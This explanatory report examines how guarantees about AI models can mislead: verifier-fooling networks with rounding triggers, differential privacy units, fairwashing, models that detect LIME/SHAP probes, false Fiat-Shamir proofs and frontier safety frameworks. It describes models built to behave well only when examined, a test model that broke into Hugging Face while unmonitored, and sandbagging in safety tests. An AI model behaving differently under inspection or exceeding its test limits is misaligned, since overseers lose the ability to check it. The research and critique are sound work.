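### Networks designed to mislead a verifier

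Other tools, called verifiers, analyse a neural network's calculations and try to prove that its label cannot change within the radius. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer could design a network to fool some verifiers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) says that their network caused rounding errors in the verifier's own calculations.

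Szász and colleagues found a more general weakness, which is that verifiers analyse a network as if it calculated with perfect precision, while real computers round. For example, adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, because the 1 is lost to rounding, but gives 1 in 64-bit. A network that contains this calculation can therefore behave differently depending on which arithmetic the computer uses.

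The researchers added such a trigger to a network that reads handwritten digits. The network read 98.11 percent of digits correctly with one kind of arithmetic and 0.11 percent with the other. They also built triggers that depend on the order in which a computer adds numbers, which can vary with hardware and software. One network with this kind of trigger worked normally when a graphics processor handled ten pictures at a time and failed when the processor handled them one at a time.

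They then tried eight well-known verifiers in ten configurations. All ten caught that last network, but all ten missed the precision-based trigger, which the researchers had set to the kind of arithmetic the verifier was not using. All ten also missed the hardest order-based trigger, although it never went off in any of the eight computing environments the researchers tried.

An honest developer can run into a related problem because of rounding errors in verification. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used pictures adjusted until they passed so narrowly that such an error could change the result. The verifier MIPVerify declared the network robust on all of them. CROWN, a more cautious verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original pictures but none of the adjusted ones.

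Researchers built these networks to deceive, as Jaeger and Hardin's malicious developer did with ordinary programs, but they built them as demonstrations. Nobody has shown that a company sold one. The remedy is to include the computer in the claim's assumptions. Szász and colleagues show that one common verification method is reliable if the computer always adds in the same order and the verifier uses the same order and rounding.

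### Epsilon and the unit of privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a system's output can reveal about any one contribution to its data, usually by adding random noise. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one contribution, and let S be any set of possible outputs. A system M meets the definition if

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for rare failures. If it is zero, seeing the output can multiply an observer's odds that the contribution is in the data by at most e^ε, where ε is epsilon. For an observer who starts at 50 percent confidence, an ε of 0.1 allows a rise to about 52 percent, an ε of 1 to 73 percent, and an ε of 2 to 88 percent. At an ε of 14, e^ε is about 1.2 million, so the guarantee allows near certainty. These are upper limits, and the system may reveal much less.

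The definition leaves open what counts as one contribution. It could be a message, a day of activity or everything a person ever submits. When the same person makes several contributions, their epsilons can add up. Suppose that somebody sends five messages a day for 30 days, and that the developer announces an ε of 1:

| Unit protected | Limit for one message | Limit for the person over 30 days |
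|---|---|---|
| One message | 1 | 150 |
| One day | 1 | 30 |
| One person | 1 | 1 |

A developer could advertise all three systems as "differentially private with an epsilon of 1". Even specialists can misread the unit. *We Need a Standard* (Dibia, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a data release whose confusing statement about its unit led researchers to think the guarantee was weaker than claimed. The release's authors had to publish a clarification. The confusing statement made their own release look worse, which suggests it was an honest mistake.

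### Apple's daily allowance

In June 2016, Apple announced that it would use differential privacy to collect some data from its customers' devices. Each device would add noise to the data before sending it, to protect it even from Apple. Apple did not publish its epsilon, so Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, determined it by reverse-engineering the software.

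They found that each item had an ε of 1 or 2, which is within the usual academic range, but a device could send several items a day. The Mac settings allowed two new words at an ε of 2 each, ten links into apps at 1 each, one search item at 1 and one emoji at 1, for a daily total of 16. The links did not yet work on the Mac, so the actual maximum was 6. iPhones with iOS 10.1.1 allowed one new word instead of two, for a maximum of 14. The allowance renewed daily, any unused part carried over, and there was no lifetime limit, so the Mac settings would permit a total of 480 over 30 days.

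Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, explained to Wired what an ε of 14 could mean for a person with a one-in-a-million medical condition whose phone reports on it every day. After one report, the company could be about 50 percent sure that the person had the condition, and after two it could be practically certain. Multiplying odds of one in a million by 1.2 million does give roughly even odds.

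Apple disputed the totals. It told Wired that the researchers had added up the epsilons of different kinds of data as if somebody could link the data. It said that it did not do so, that it discarded identifiers such as IP addresses and did not build profiles of individuals, and that participation was voluntary. Aleksandra Korolova replied that differential privacy is supposed to protect people even if the company behaves as badly as possible, and that Apple could change its other safeguards without telling anyone.

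Korolova has the better argument about the guarantee. Apple's safeguards may have protected its customers well, but customers had to trust Apple to maintain those safeguards, and Apple had advertised a method that was supposed to make such trust unnecessary. Apple's objection still matters for the practical risk, because an attacker cannot combine a phone's reports without knowing which ones came from that phone.

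Apple later published its settings for newer software in an overview titled *Differential Privacy*. It lists an ε of 4 for most items and 2 for health data, along with the number of reports allowed each day. Apple gives no total, but the listed limits add up to an ε of 38 a day, or 30 if two of the features share a limit. Under the overview's noise formula, a device gives the wrong answer to a single yes-or-no question with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), which is less than 2 percent when ε is 4.

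The overview states that Apple "can never associate the data it receives to any individual user", but acknowledges that somebody could in theory learn about a user's activity from a large number of that user's reports. In 2022, Andrea Gadotti and colleagues described an attack of this kind, according to Imperial College London. The attacker sorts the possible items into groups, then uses a user's noisy reports from several collections to work out which group the user prefers. The researchers consider the attack a concern where ε is large, as in Apple's system.

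Keeping ε secret was convenient for Apple, which competes on privacy, but none of this shows that the company meant to mislead anyone. McSherry called Apple's system "an interesting and probably good first step". For comparison, Wired reported that Google's system for Chrome had an ε of 2 per item and a lifetime limit of 8 or 9.

### VaultGemma and repeated text

Google was much more open about VaultGemma, a small, one-billion-parameter language model released in September 2025. It trained the whole model with differential privacy and published the guarantee, an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 in ten billion. The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model reads.

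According to the technical report *VaultGemma* (2025), Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. It sampled most sources fewer than three times but some documents up to seven times, and it counted each copy as a separate unit. If a document fits in one sequence and appears seven times, the limit for that document is therefore an ε of 14, the same as for a day's reports from an iPhone in 2017. Any copies of the text from other websites also count as separate units.

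The δ is also larger than it looks. Google's training data came to about 13 trillion tokens, or nearly 13 billion sequences. A system that published each sequence in full with probability δ would meet the definition, and would publish one or two of them on average. VaultGemma's training method does not do this, but the two published numbers alone would not rule it out.

Sinha and McKenna (2025), who worked on the model, explain the unit clearly in a blog post also called *VaultGemma*. If a fact appears in only one sequence, they write, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but if it appears in many, the model will generally be able to provide it. They add that protecting whole users would be better where a developer knows which data belong to whom. Google could hardly have done that for text from the open web. Google DeepMind's product page, *VaultGemma*, is less carefully worded.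 It says that differential privacy is used "to prevent memorization and leaking of training data examples" and that the model "helps ensure privacy compliance", although it does state ε and δ and use the word "sequence-level".

Google also tested for memorization by giving the model the first 50 tokens of about a million samples from the training data and checking whether it continued each with the next 50. Google found no exact or approximate memorization.

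*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi) reports a similar test on different text, about 15,000 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6 percent of the continuations exactly, compared with 10.9 percent for Gemma 2 2B, a model from the same family trained without differential privacy. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's figure rose to 9.8 percent.

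Diwan and colleagues say that this does not contradict Google's guarantee. They did not have VaultGemma's training data, so they could not confirm how often each passage appeared in it. Gemma 2 2B is also twice as large as VaultGemma, and larger models tend to memorize more. But Llama 3.2 1B, which is about VaultGemma's size, scored 10.7 percent. Differential privacy therefore seems to have helped even with repeated text, though much less than a buyer might infer from the product page.

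Google's test used a method from its earlier reports on Gemma models, so there is no sign that it picked an easy test for this model. But a random sample consists mostly of text that appears rarely in the training data, and the theorem already protects such text. Testing text that appears often, where the theorem's protection is weaker, would have been more informative.

### Fair-looking explanations for biased models

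A bank that decides on loans with a complicated model may have to show that the model is fair. One way is to publish a surrogate, a simple set of rules that usually gives the same decisions as the real model. *Fairwashing* (2019) showed, in experiments on real-world data, that a company could use a surrogate to make a biased model look fair. Its program, LaundryML, generates many sets of simple rules and searches for one that closely matches the real model's decisions but treats groups more equally.

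Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and that the model approves 60 of the men and 40 of the women. A surrogate set of rules that rejects ten of those men and approves ten more women approves 50 of each. It agrees with the model on 180 of the 200 decisions, so the bank can truthfully say that the surrogate is 90 percent accurate and treats men and women equally, even though the 20 decisions it changed are the ones that made the model unequal.

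Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that such a surrogate can also justify unfair decisions about people it was not designed for, and that one made for one model can work for others. They conclude that fairwashing will be hard to detect, and suggest calculating the range of unfairness among all surrogates that agree closely with the model. In the example, surrogates with 90 percent agreement could show any gap from 0 to 40 percentage points, so a report of no gap is nearly worthless.

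A company can also mislead individual applicants without saying anything false. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a hypothetical bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that they would have received the loan if they had belonged to a different group, or that they would have received it if they had earned twice as much. Both explanations may be true, but only the first would give the applicant grounds to complain.

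A developer can fool even an auditor who chooses the method of explanation. LIME and SHAP, two popular methods, explain a decision by changing details of the applicant's record and checking how the model's output changes. Many of the changed records do not resemble real people; one might describe a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that detect such records. The models discriminated by race on real people's records but used a harmless feature on the artificial ones, so the explanations mostly pointed to the harmless feature. One test used COMPAS, a dataset on American criminal defendants.

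This resembles what Szász and colleagues did, since in both cases the model behaves well only when it is being examined. Better explanation methods may help, and *SHLIME* (2025) proposes one intended to resist the attack. But a developer who knows how the new method creates its artificial records could try to detect those too. Auditors would be safer if they could test the model on real records that the developer cannot tell apart from ordinary customers' applications.

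All of these results come from researchers acting as a dishonest company. They show that the deception is possible and takes few resources, but not how often it happens.

### Cryptographic proofs about hidden models

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince others that a statement about its model is true without revealing anything else about the model. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. It can then prove a statement such as "the model behind this commitment answered 97 percent of these questions correctly".

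If the proof system is secure, the developer cannot lie about the calculation. But the developer may have chosen both the questions and the program that marks the answers. It could train the model on those questions, or leave out the ones the model got wrong, and the proof would still be correct. The proof also does not show that customers get their answers from the same model. It would be more informative for the developer to commit to a model before an outsider chooses the questions. The developer would then attach a proof to every answer it sells, showing that the answer came from that model.

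The choice of program can also undermine the proof system itself. In many proof systems, a verifier asks the prover an unpredictable question and checks the answer. This is inconvenient when thousands of people want to check the same proof, so most practical systems use a shortcut from 1986 called the Fiat-Shamir transform. The prover calculates the question by applying a hash function to its own earlier messages. The hash function scrambles the messages so thoroughly that the prover should be unable to steer the result.

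Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, used this shortcut to prove false statements in a standard and popular system. (Rothblum works for Succinct, which makes SP1, and the other two work for the Ethereum Foundation.) In a simplified example, a program outputs two numbers and the prover claims that both are 0. To save time, the verifier picks a random number r and checks only that the first output plus r times the second is 0. If r is unpredictable, a wrong pair of numbers will almost certainly fail. With Fiat-Shamir, however, a program can contain the hash function and calculate r for itself. If r is 5, the program outputs −5 and 1, and the false claim passes because −5 + 5 × 1 is 0.

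This works only if the prover chooses the program. But Khovratovich and colleagues also showed that for any program and any false output, they could write a second program that always behaves the same as the first and "prove" that it produces that output. A reviewer who tested only the second program's behavior would find nothing wrong. The reviewer would have to read its code and look for a copy of the hash function that its task doesn't require.

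Researchers had proved Fiat-Shamir secure only by assuming that the hash function is perfectly random. *How to prove false statements? (Part 2)*, on the blog Cryptography Engineering, calls such idealised assumptions bogus because they can create confidence in schemes that are insecure in practice. Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, calls the attacked situations "still highly contrived" but agrees that the result rules out a general proof of security. *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) has since extended the work to another common way of encoding programs.

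A developer proving a claim about its own model is unusually well placed to exploit this kind of flaw, because it may write the program as well as the proof. No developer is known to have done so. The simplest protection is for the relying party to write the program, or at least to settle its exact code before the developer sees the details of the proof system.

### Why researchers start with simple properties

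The researchers who developed these guarantees can fairly say that they had to start with something they could prove. Adaptive attacks kept breaking defences that developers had only tested, whereas a certificate covers every attack within its radius. When Cohen and colleagues published their method, nobody had made any other certified defence work on full-size ImageNet images. They also proved that nobody could certify a larger radius from the same information about the classifier.

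A simple guarantee can be extended into a stronger one. Google Research's *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* explains how to turn protection for single examples into protection for whole users. The developer limits how many examples each user contributes, then either adds more noise or changes how training selects the data. A stronger guarantee usually makes the model worse, and the loss in performance is already large. VaultGemma correctly answers 11 percent of the questions in TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while a comparable Gemma model without differential privacy answers 40 percent. Protecting whole users might have made VaultGemma too weak for anyone to want it.

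This defence works for a researcher who names the property precisely, as Cohen and colleagues did, but it is much weaker for a company that sells the result under a broader name. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) warns that developers could use the label "differential privacy" to imply a guarantee that a large epsilon does not provide. NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software will make it impossible to identify anyone in a database. It published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help buyers assess such promises.

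### What developers would need to disclose

Most of the missing information would fit on a page:

| Guarantee | What a reader needs to know |
|---|---|
| Certified robustness | Certified accuracy at several radii, next to ordinary accuracy; sample pictures showing the largest changes covered and some everyday changes that are not; the hardware and arithmetic that the proof assumes |
| Differential privacy | ε, δ and the protected unit; the largest total for one person over the whole period of collection; how often the same information may be repeated |
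| Surrogates and explanations | Agreement with the real model, separately for each group; the range of unfairness among equally accurate surrogates; who chose the method and the cases |
| Proofs about hidden models | Who chose the data and the program, and whether the developer had already committed to the model; the program's exact code; whether customers can check that they are using the same model |

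Experts largely agree on what developers should disclose about differential privacy. The 12 whom Dibia and colleagues interviewed considered ε, δ and the privacy unit vital. They agreed less about which values are acceptable, so a label could list these parameters without showing buyers whether the protection is enough. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) examines a proposed public register where buyers could compare systems. With such a register, Tang and colleagues would not have had to reverse-engineer Apple's software.

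Publishing every detail of a certified robustness result can do harm. Cullen and colleagues warn that the certified radius for an individual picture helps an attacker, because it shows which changes to the picture cannot succeed. They recommend giving these certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. A developer can follow this advice and still publish overall accuracy and the list of changes the guarantee does not cover.

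## Frontier AI companies setting their own thresholds and tests

Nobody can yet prove that a language model is unable to help someone build a weapon. The companies that make the most capable models instead rely on tests and judgement, under mostly self-written rules called safety frameworks.

### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a typical example. The company names a danger, sets a threshold, chooses tests, tries to bring out the model's full ability and judges the result. It has some discretion at each step.

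OpenAI tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. To qualify, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These definitions limit what OpenAI tracks before any testing starts. In 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking political persuasion under the framework because it did not fit the definition of severe harm, and left it to other company policies. OpenAI also keeps a list of dangers it is studying but does not yet track, such as a model that deliberately does badly in safety tests.

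A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. A model reaches High for biology if it gives a novice "meaningful" help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Fixing the comparison at 2021 is a strict choice, because each new model might add little to the one before it. But OpenAI attaches no number to "meaningful". One of its two definitions of Critical for AI research is progress at five times the 2024 rate, sustained for several months, so nobody could confirm that a model had met it until the months had passed. (The other definition, an AI agent better than any human research scientist, is supposed to give earlier warning.)

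OpenAI's evaluation suite consists mainly of automated tests. The company decides in advance which score on each test suggests that a model may have reached a threshold. It can add slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts.

Next, the company must decide how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities, a process researchers call elicitation. A model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one. OpenAI therefore promises to test a version that rarely refuses, at its highest settings and with the best supporting software available, and it treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability. The result also depends on how many attempts the model gets. If a model succeeds at a task 10 percent of the time, it has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a company could truthfully report either figure.

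Finally, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the scores and uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether the model has reached a threshold. If it has, the group also judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

### Picking the best of 20 tests

A company that runs many safety tests can publish one that its model passed by luck. If an unsafe model has a 10 percent chance of passing any one test by luck, it has an 88 percent chance of passing at least one of 20 independent tests (1 − 0.9²⁰).

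Outsiders learn almost nothing from a pass if the developer ran many tests and picked one that the model passed. Suppose that half of all models are safe, and that a safe model passes any one test 90 percent of the time and an unsafe model 10 percent of the time. A pass on a test chosen in advance raises the probability that the model is safe from 50 to 90 percent. A pass picked from 20 tests raises it only to 53 percent, because nearly every model would pass at least one. The effect is smaller in practice because a model that fails one test will probably fail others that measure the same ability.

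The rule for combining tests can also work against the company. If a model had to pass three independent tests, an unsafe one would pass all three only 0.1 percent of the time.

The rule for when to run a second test also matters. OpenAI's advisory group can clear a model whose automated scores look safe, or ask for a deep dive if it wants more evidence. Suppose each test has an independent 10 percent chance of passing an unsafe model. If a company orders a second test only after a bad first result, and lets the second test decide, an unsafe model has two chances to pass and the company wrongly clears it 19 percent of the time. Requiring good results on both tests would cut that to 1 percent. OpenAI has a sensible reason to follow up bad scores, because it uses some cheap tests only to rule danger out, and a bad score on those doesn't establish that a model is dangerous. But outsiders would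 need to know how often it also double-checks good scores.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, measured selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models and the votes determine a public ranking. The researchers found that the site let some companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. When the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, their scores differed by 17 points. If chance errors typically shift a score by 10 points, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high.

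The organisation behind the ranking replied that its policy on private testing was public, and that it is not unfair to anyone if one company chooses to submit more versions than another. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes in the same ranking. The study also covers only a popularity ranking, so it shows that companies will select among scores when the rules allow it and the result affects sales, but not that they have done so with safety tests.

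### Anthropic's change to its security standard

A company can also change a standard shortly before having to meet it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. ASL-3 includes a security standard meant to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who stole them could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards.

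Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but it could not rule this out.

About a week earlier, it had narrowed the security standard. The previous text covered threats from the company's own staff, except highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new text also excluded any insider who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights.

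Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, accused Anthropic of quietly weakening the requirement at the last minute so that it could meet it. Greenblatt thought that a large share of the technical staff might have this kind of access, though Anthropic had not published a figure. The standard still covered criminal gangs, but they often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that does not protect the weights from its employees may struggle to protect them from criminals.

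Anthropic considered the change minor. It argued that theft of the weights contributes little to the danger that had triggered ASL-3, namely that amateurs might use the model to make weapons. It also promised better protection against insiders as it prepared for the next level, ASL-4. Greenblatt answered that somebody might steal the weights for another reason and then spread them widely.

Anthropic removed an attacker from its threat model. The timing suggests it did so for commercial convenience, since the old text might have delayed a launch, but Anthropic has not published enough to show whether it could have met the old standard. It recorded the change in the policy's public list of revisions, which suggests it was not trying to deceive anyone.

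In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with a third version, which separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic reasoned that a pause by one company would achieve little if its rivals carried on.

### The clause about less careful rivals

OpenAI's framework includes a similar idea. If another company releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own required safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the other company, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

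A reasonable argument supports the clause. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 percent of dangerous requests while a rival's stop 80 percent. Most criminals will use the rival's model, so cutting OpenAI's figure to 95 percent might add little harm and might spare many legitimate users from wrongful refusals.

But 81 percent would also be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk ought to prevent such a large cut, though OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition. A criminal who fails with one model may try another, in which case every company's safeguards matter. The clause lets the least careful company influence how careful the others have to be. Outsiders would at least find out, because OpenAI's own rules forbid it from using the clause in secret.

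### Reports that do not explain their conclusions

After testing a model, companies publish a report on its dangerous abilities. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices, reviewed the reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). Stein-Perlman mainly objected that the companies seldom explain why their results indicate safety, especially for biological weapons and cyberattacks.

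OpenAI, for instance, reported its model o3's results on several biology tests. o3 matched or beat human experts on most of them. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that the model had not reached the High threshold, and did not say what score would have changed its mind. Google DeepMind published multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without human scores to compare them with. Stein-Perlman also thought the companies drew out less of their models' abilities than a determined user could, and disclosed too little for outsiders to tell how much they had missed.

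The review relied on public reports, so it can't show that the conclusions were wrong. A company may have good evidence that it does not want to publish, because details of a weapons test could be dangerous. Companies have also sometimes erred on the side of caution when they were unsure, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document written to satisfy new laws, the company says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

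This is a good answer to the charge that companies always round down, but not to Stein-Perlman's main complaint. A reader who doesn't know which score would have led to the opposite decision can't tell whether the company chose the pass mark before or after it saw the result.

### Astra and the unwritten safeguards

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply the highest level of its framework for the first time. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

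The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a "Critical standard". OpenAI had not written that standard. It had expected to update the framework before any such model existed, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that it announced the rewrite after concluding that Astra might already be one.

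OpenAI paused both its work on Astra and its largest training run. It also required new monitoring during the training of its most capable models. The monitoring samples every token a model produces, is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and adds about 20 percent to the computing cost. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and described stronger safeguards for the model's release.

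OpenAI therefore had to stop, and it was also writing the conditions for starting again while it had a valuable model waiting. It would have been better to write them earlier, but nobody could have known in detail which safeguards would work against abilities that no model yet had. OpenAI could have avoided much of the burden by rating Astra only High, so the rating it gave looks sincere. That doesn't show that the safeguards were sufficient, which OpenAI also judged for itself.

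In another event that summer, OpenAI was too lenient. During a test, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin writes that OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on that model because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. This sounds like an honest mistake, though leaving the monitoring off also saved money.

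OpenAI has since turned to safety cases, the structured arguments that the offshore and nuclear industries use. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that a developer should have to document its safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigations. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that AI developers will find it hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new behaviour.

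By November, OpenAI had gone further, announcing in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases and that a model now needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. In the older industries, a regulator can reject a safety case. If OpenAI's leadership has the last word, as it does under the Preparedness Framework, a safety case may improve the company's thinking without giving anyone else a veto.

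### The UK institute's cyber range

Outsiders have checked one important part of OpenAI's judgement. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges and asks models to break into them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range simulating a small, weakly defended company. AISI then planned harder ranges.

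The hardest range so far is Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike in the earlier ranges, the builders left no weak path for models to find, and Zero Energy follows many recommended practices for defending a network.

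AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

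The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

Twelve successes in 12 attempts are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra usually succeeds on this network. If its true success rate were below about 78 percent, the chance of 12 straight successes would be less than 5 percent. The result is weaker evidence about other networks, because nobody was actively defending Zero Energy and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start.

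AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. OpenAI did not design this test, and AISI has no product to sell, so the agreement counts in OpenAI's favour. However, AISI knew OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra before publishing, so its conclusion was not blind.

The institute also tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, and says its results do not describe the models in public use. Switching the safeguards off was the right way to measure ability. But a decision to release a model depends on two judgements, that the company has measured the danger correctly and that its safeguards contain it, and Zero Energy supports only the first.

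Even when outsiders run the tests, a company can choose which results to quote. The security company Irregular evaluated GPT-6 Astra on a different set of problems, including attacks on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones, 39 percent of the hard ones and none of the "Elite" ones. Using only results from competent outsiders, a company could show off the model by quoting its perfect record on Zero Energy or play down the danger by quoting its zero on the Elite challenges.

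OpenAI has also let assessors work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and sets out protocols for agreeing the scope of the work, settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. These are the right subjects to cover, but access is still by invitation, and a company can decline to renew an invitation after an unwelcome report.

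### California and the European Union

Current rules mostly require companies to have a framework but let them set the thresholds. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and avoid misleading statements about their compliance. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million.

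The law defines catastrophic risk but does not say how capable a model must be before a company has to act. A company can therefore set weak thresholds and comply by publishing and meeting them. The penalty for breaking a promise also gives companies a reason to promise less. The law would have allowed Anthropic's 2025 change if the company had published the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

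The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". One way for developers to show that they comply is to follow a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted in consultation with companies and others. Every signatory must assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must define levels of risk for these dangers, explain which levels they consider acceptable, and report to the EU's AI Office. They must usually bring in independent evaluators, but are exempt if, for instance, they have looked for qualified ones and found none.

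OpenAI set a higher threshold for harm in its Preparedness Framework, which it wrote for its own purposes, than in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy California and EU rules. The Frontier Governance Framework covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in losses. An AI-assisted attack that killed 500 people and cost $20 billion would fall under it, but would not count as severe harm under the Preparedness Framework.

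OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion under its own framework, but its legal document also covers harmful manipulation because the European code requires the company to consider it. The code leaves the levels of risk to the company. OpenAI's document describes three tiers of ability for cyberattacks, the highest of which repeats the company's own definition of Critical almost word for word. OpenAI sets no tiers for manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that watching how people use a model after release works better for this danger than testing beforehand. That may be true, but it means that no test result before release would count as too dangerous.

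### The White House accord

The newest American rules are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump, whose administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, the two-page text calls for four layers of control:

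- Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

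The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The signatories later agreed to deadlines. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

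The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards they will presumably use. This could help if the auditors get a say in the standards, but it could also let a company agree on standards it already knows it can meet. Either way, the auditor checks under the accord whether the controls work, not whether the company chose the right controls or set its thresholds low enough.

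Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. An auditor might agree to a narrow scope that leaves out the main risks, or judge controls it had helped design. Customers might still read a favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent checks on the auditors' work. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, also calls for rules and argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

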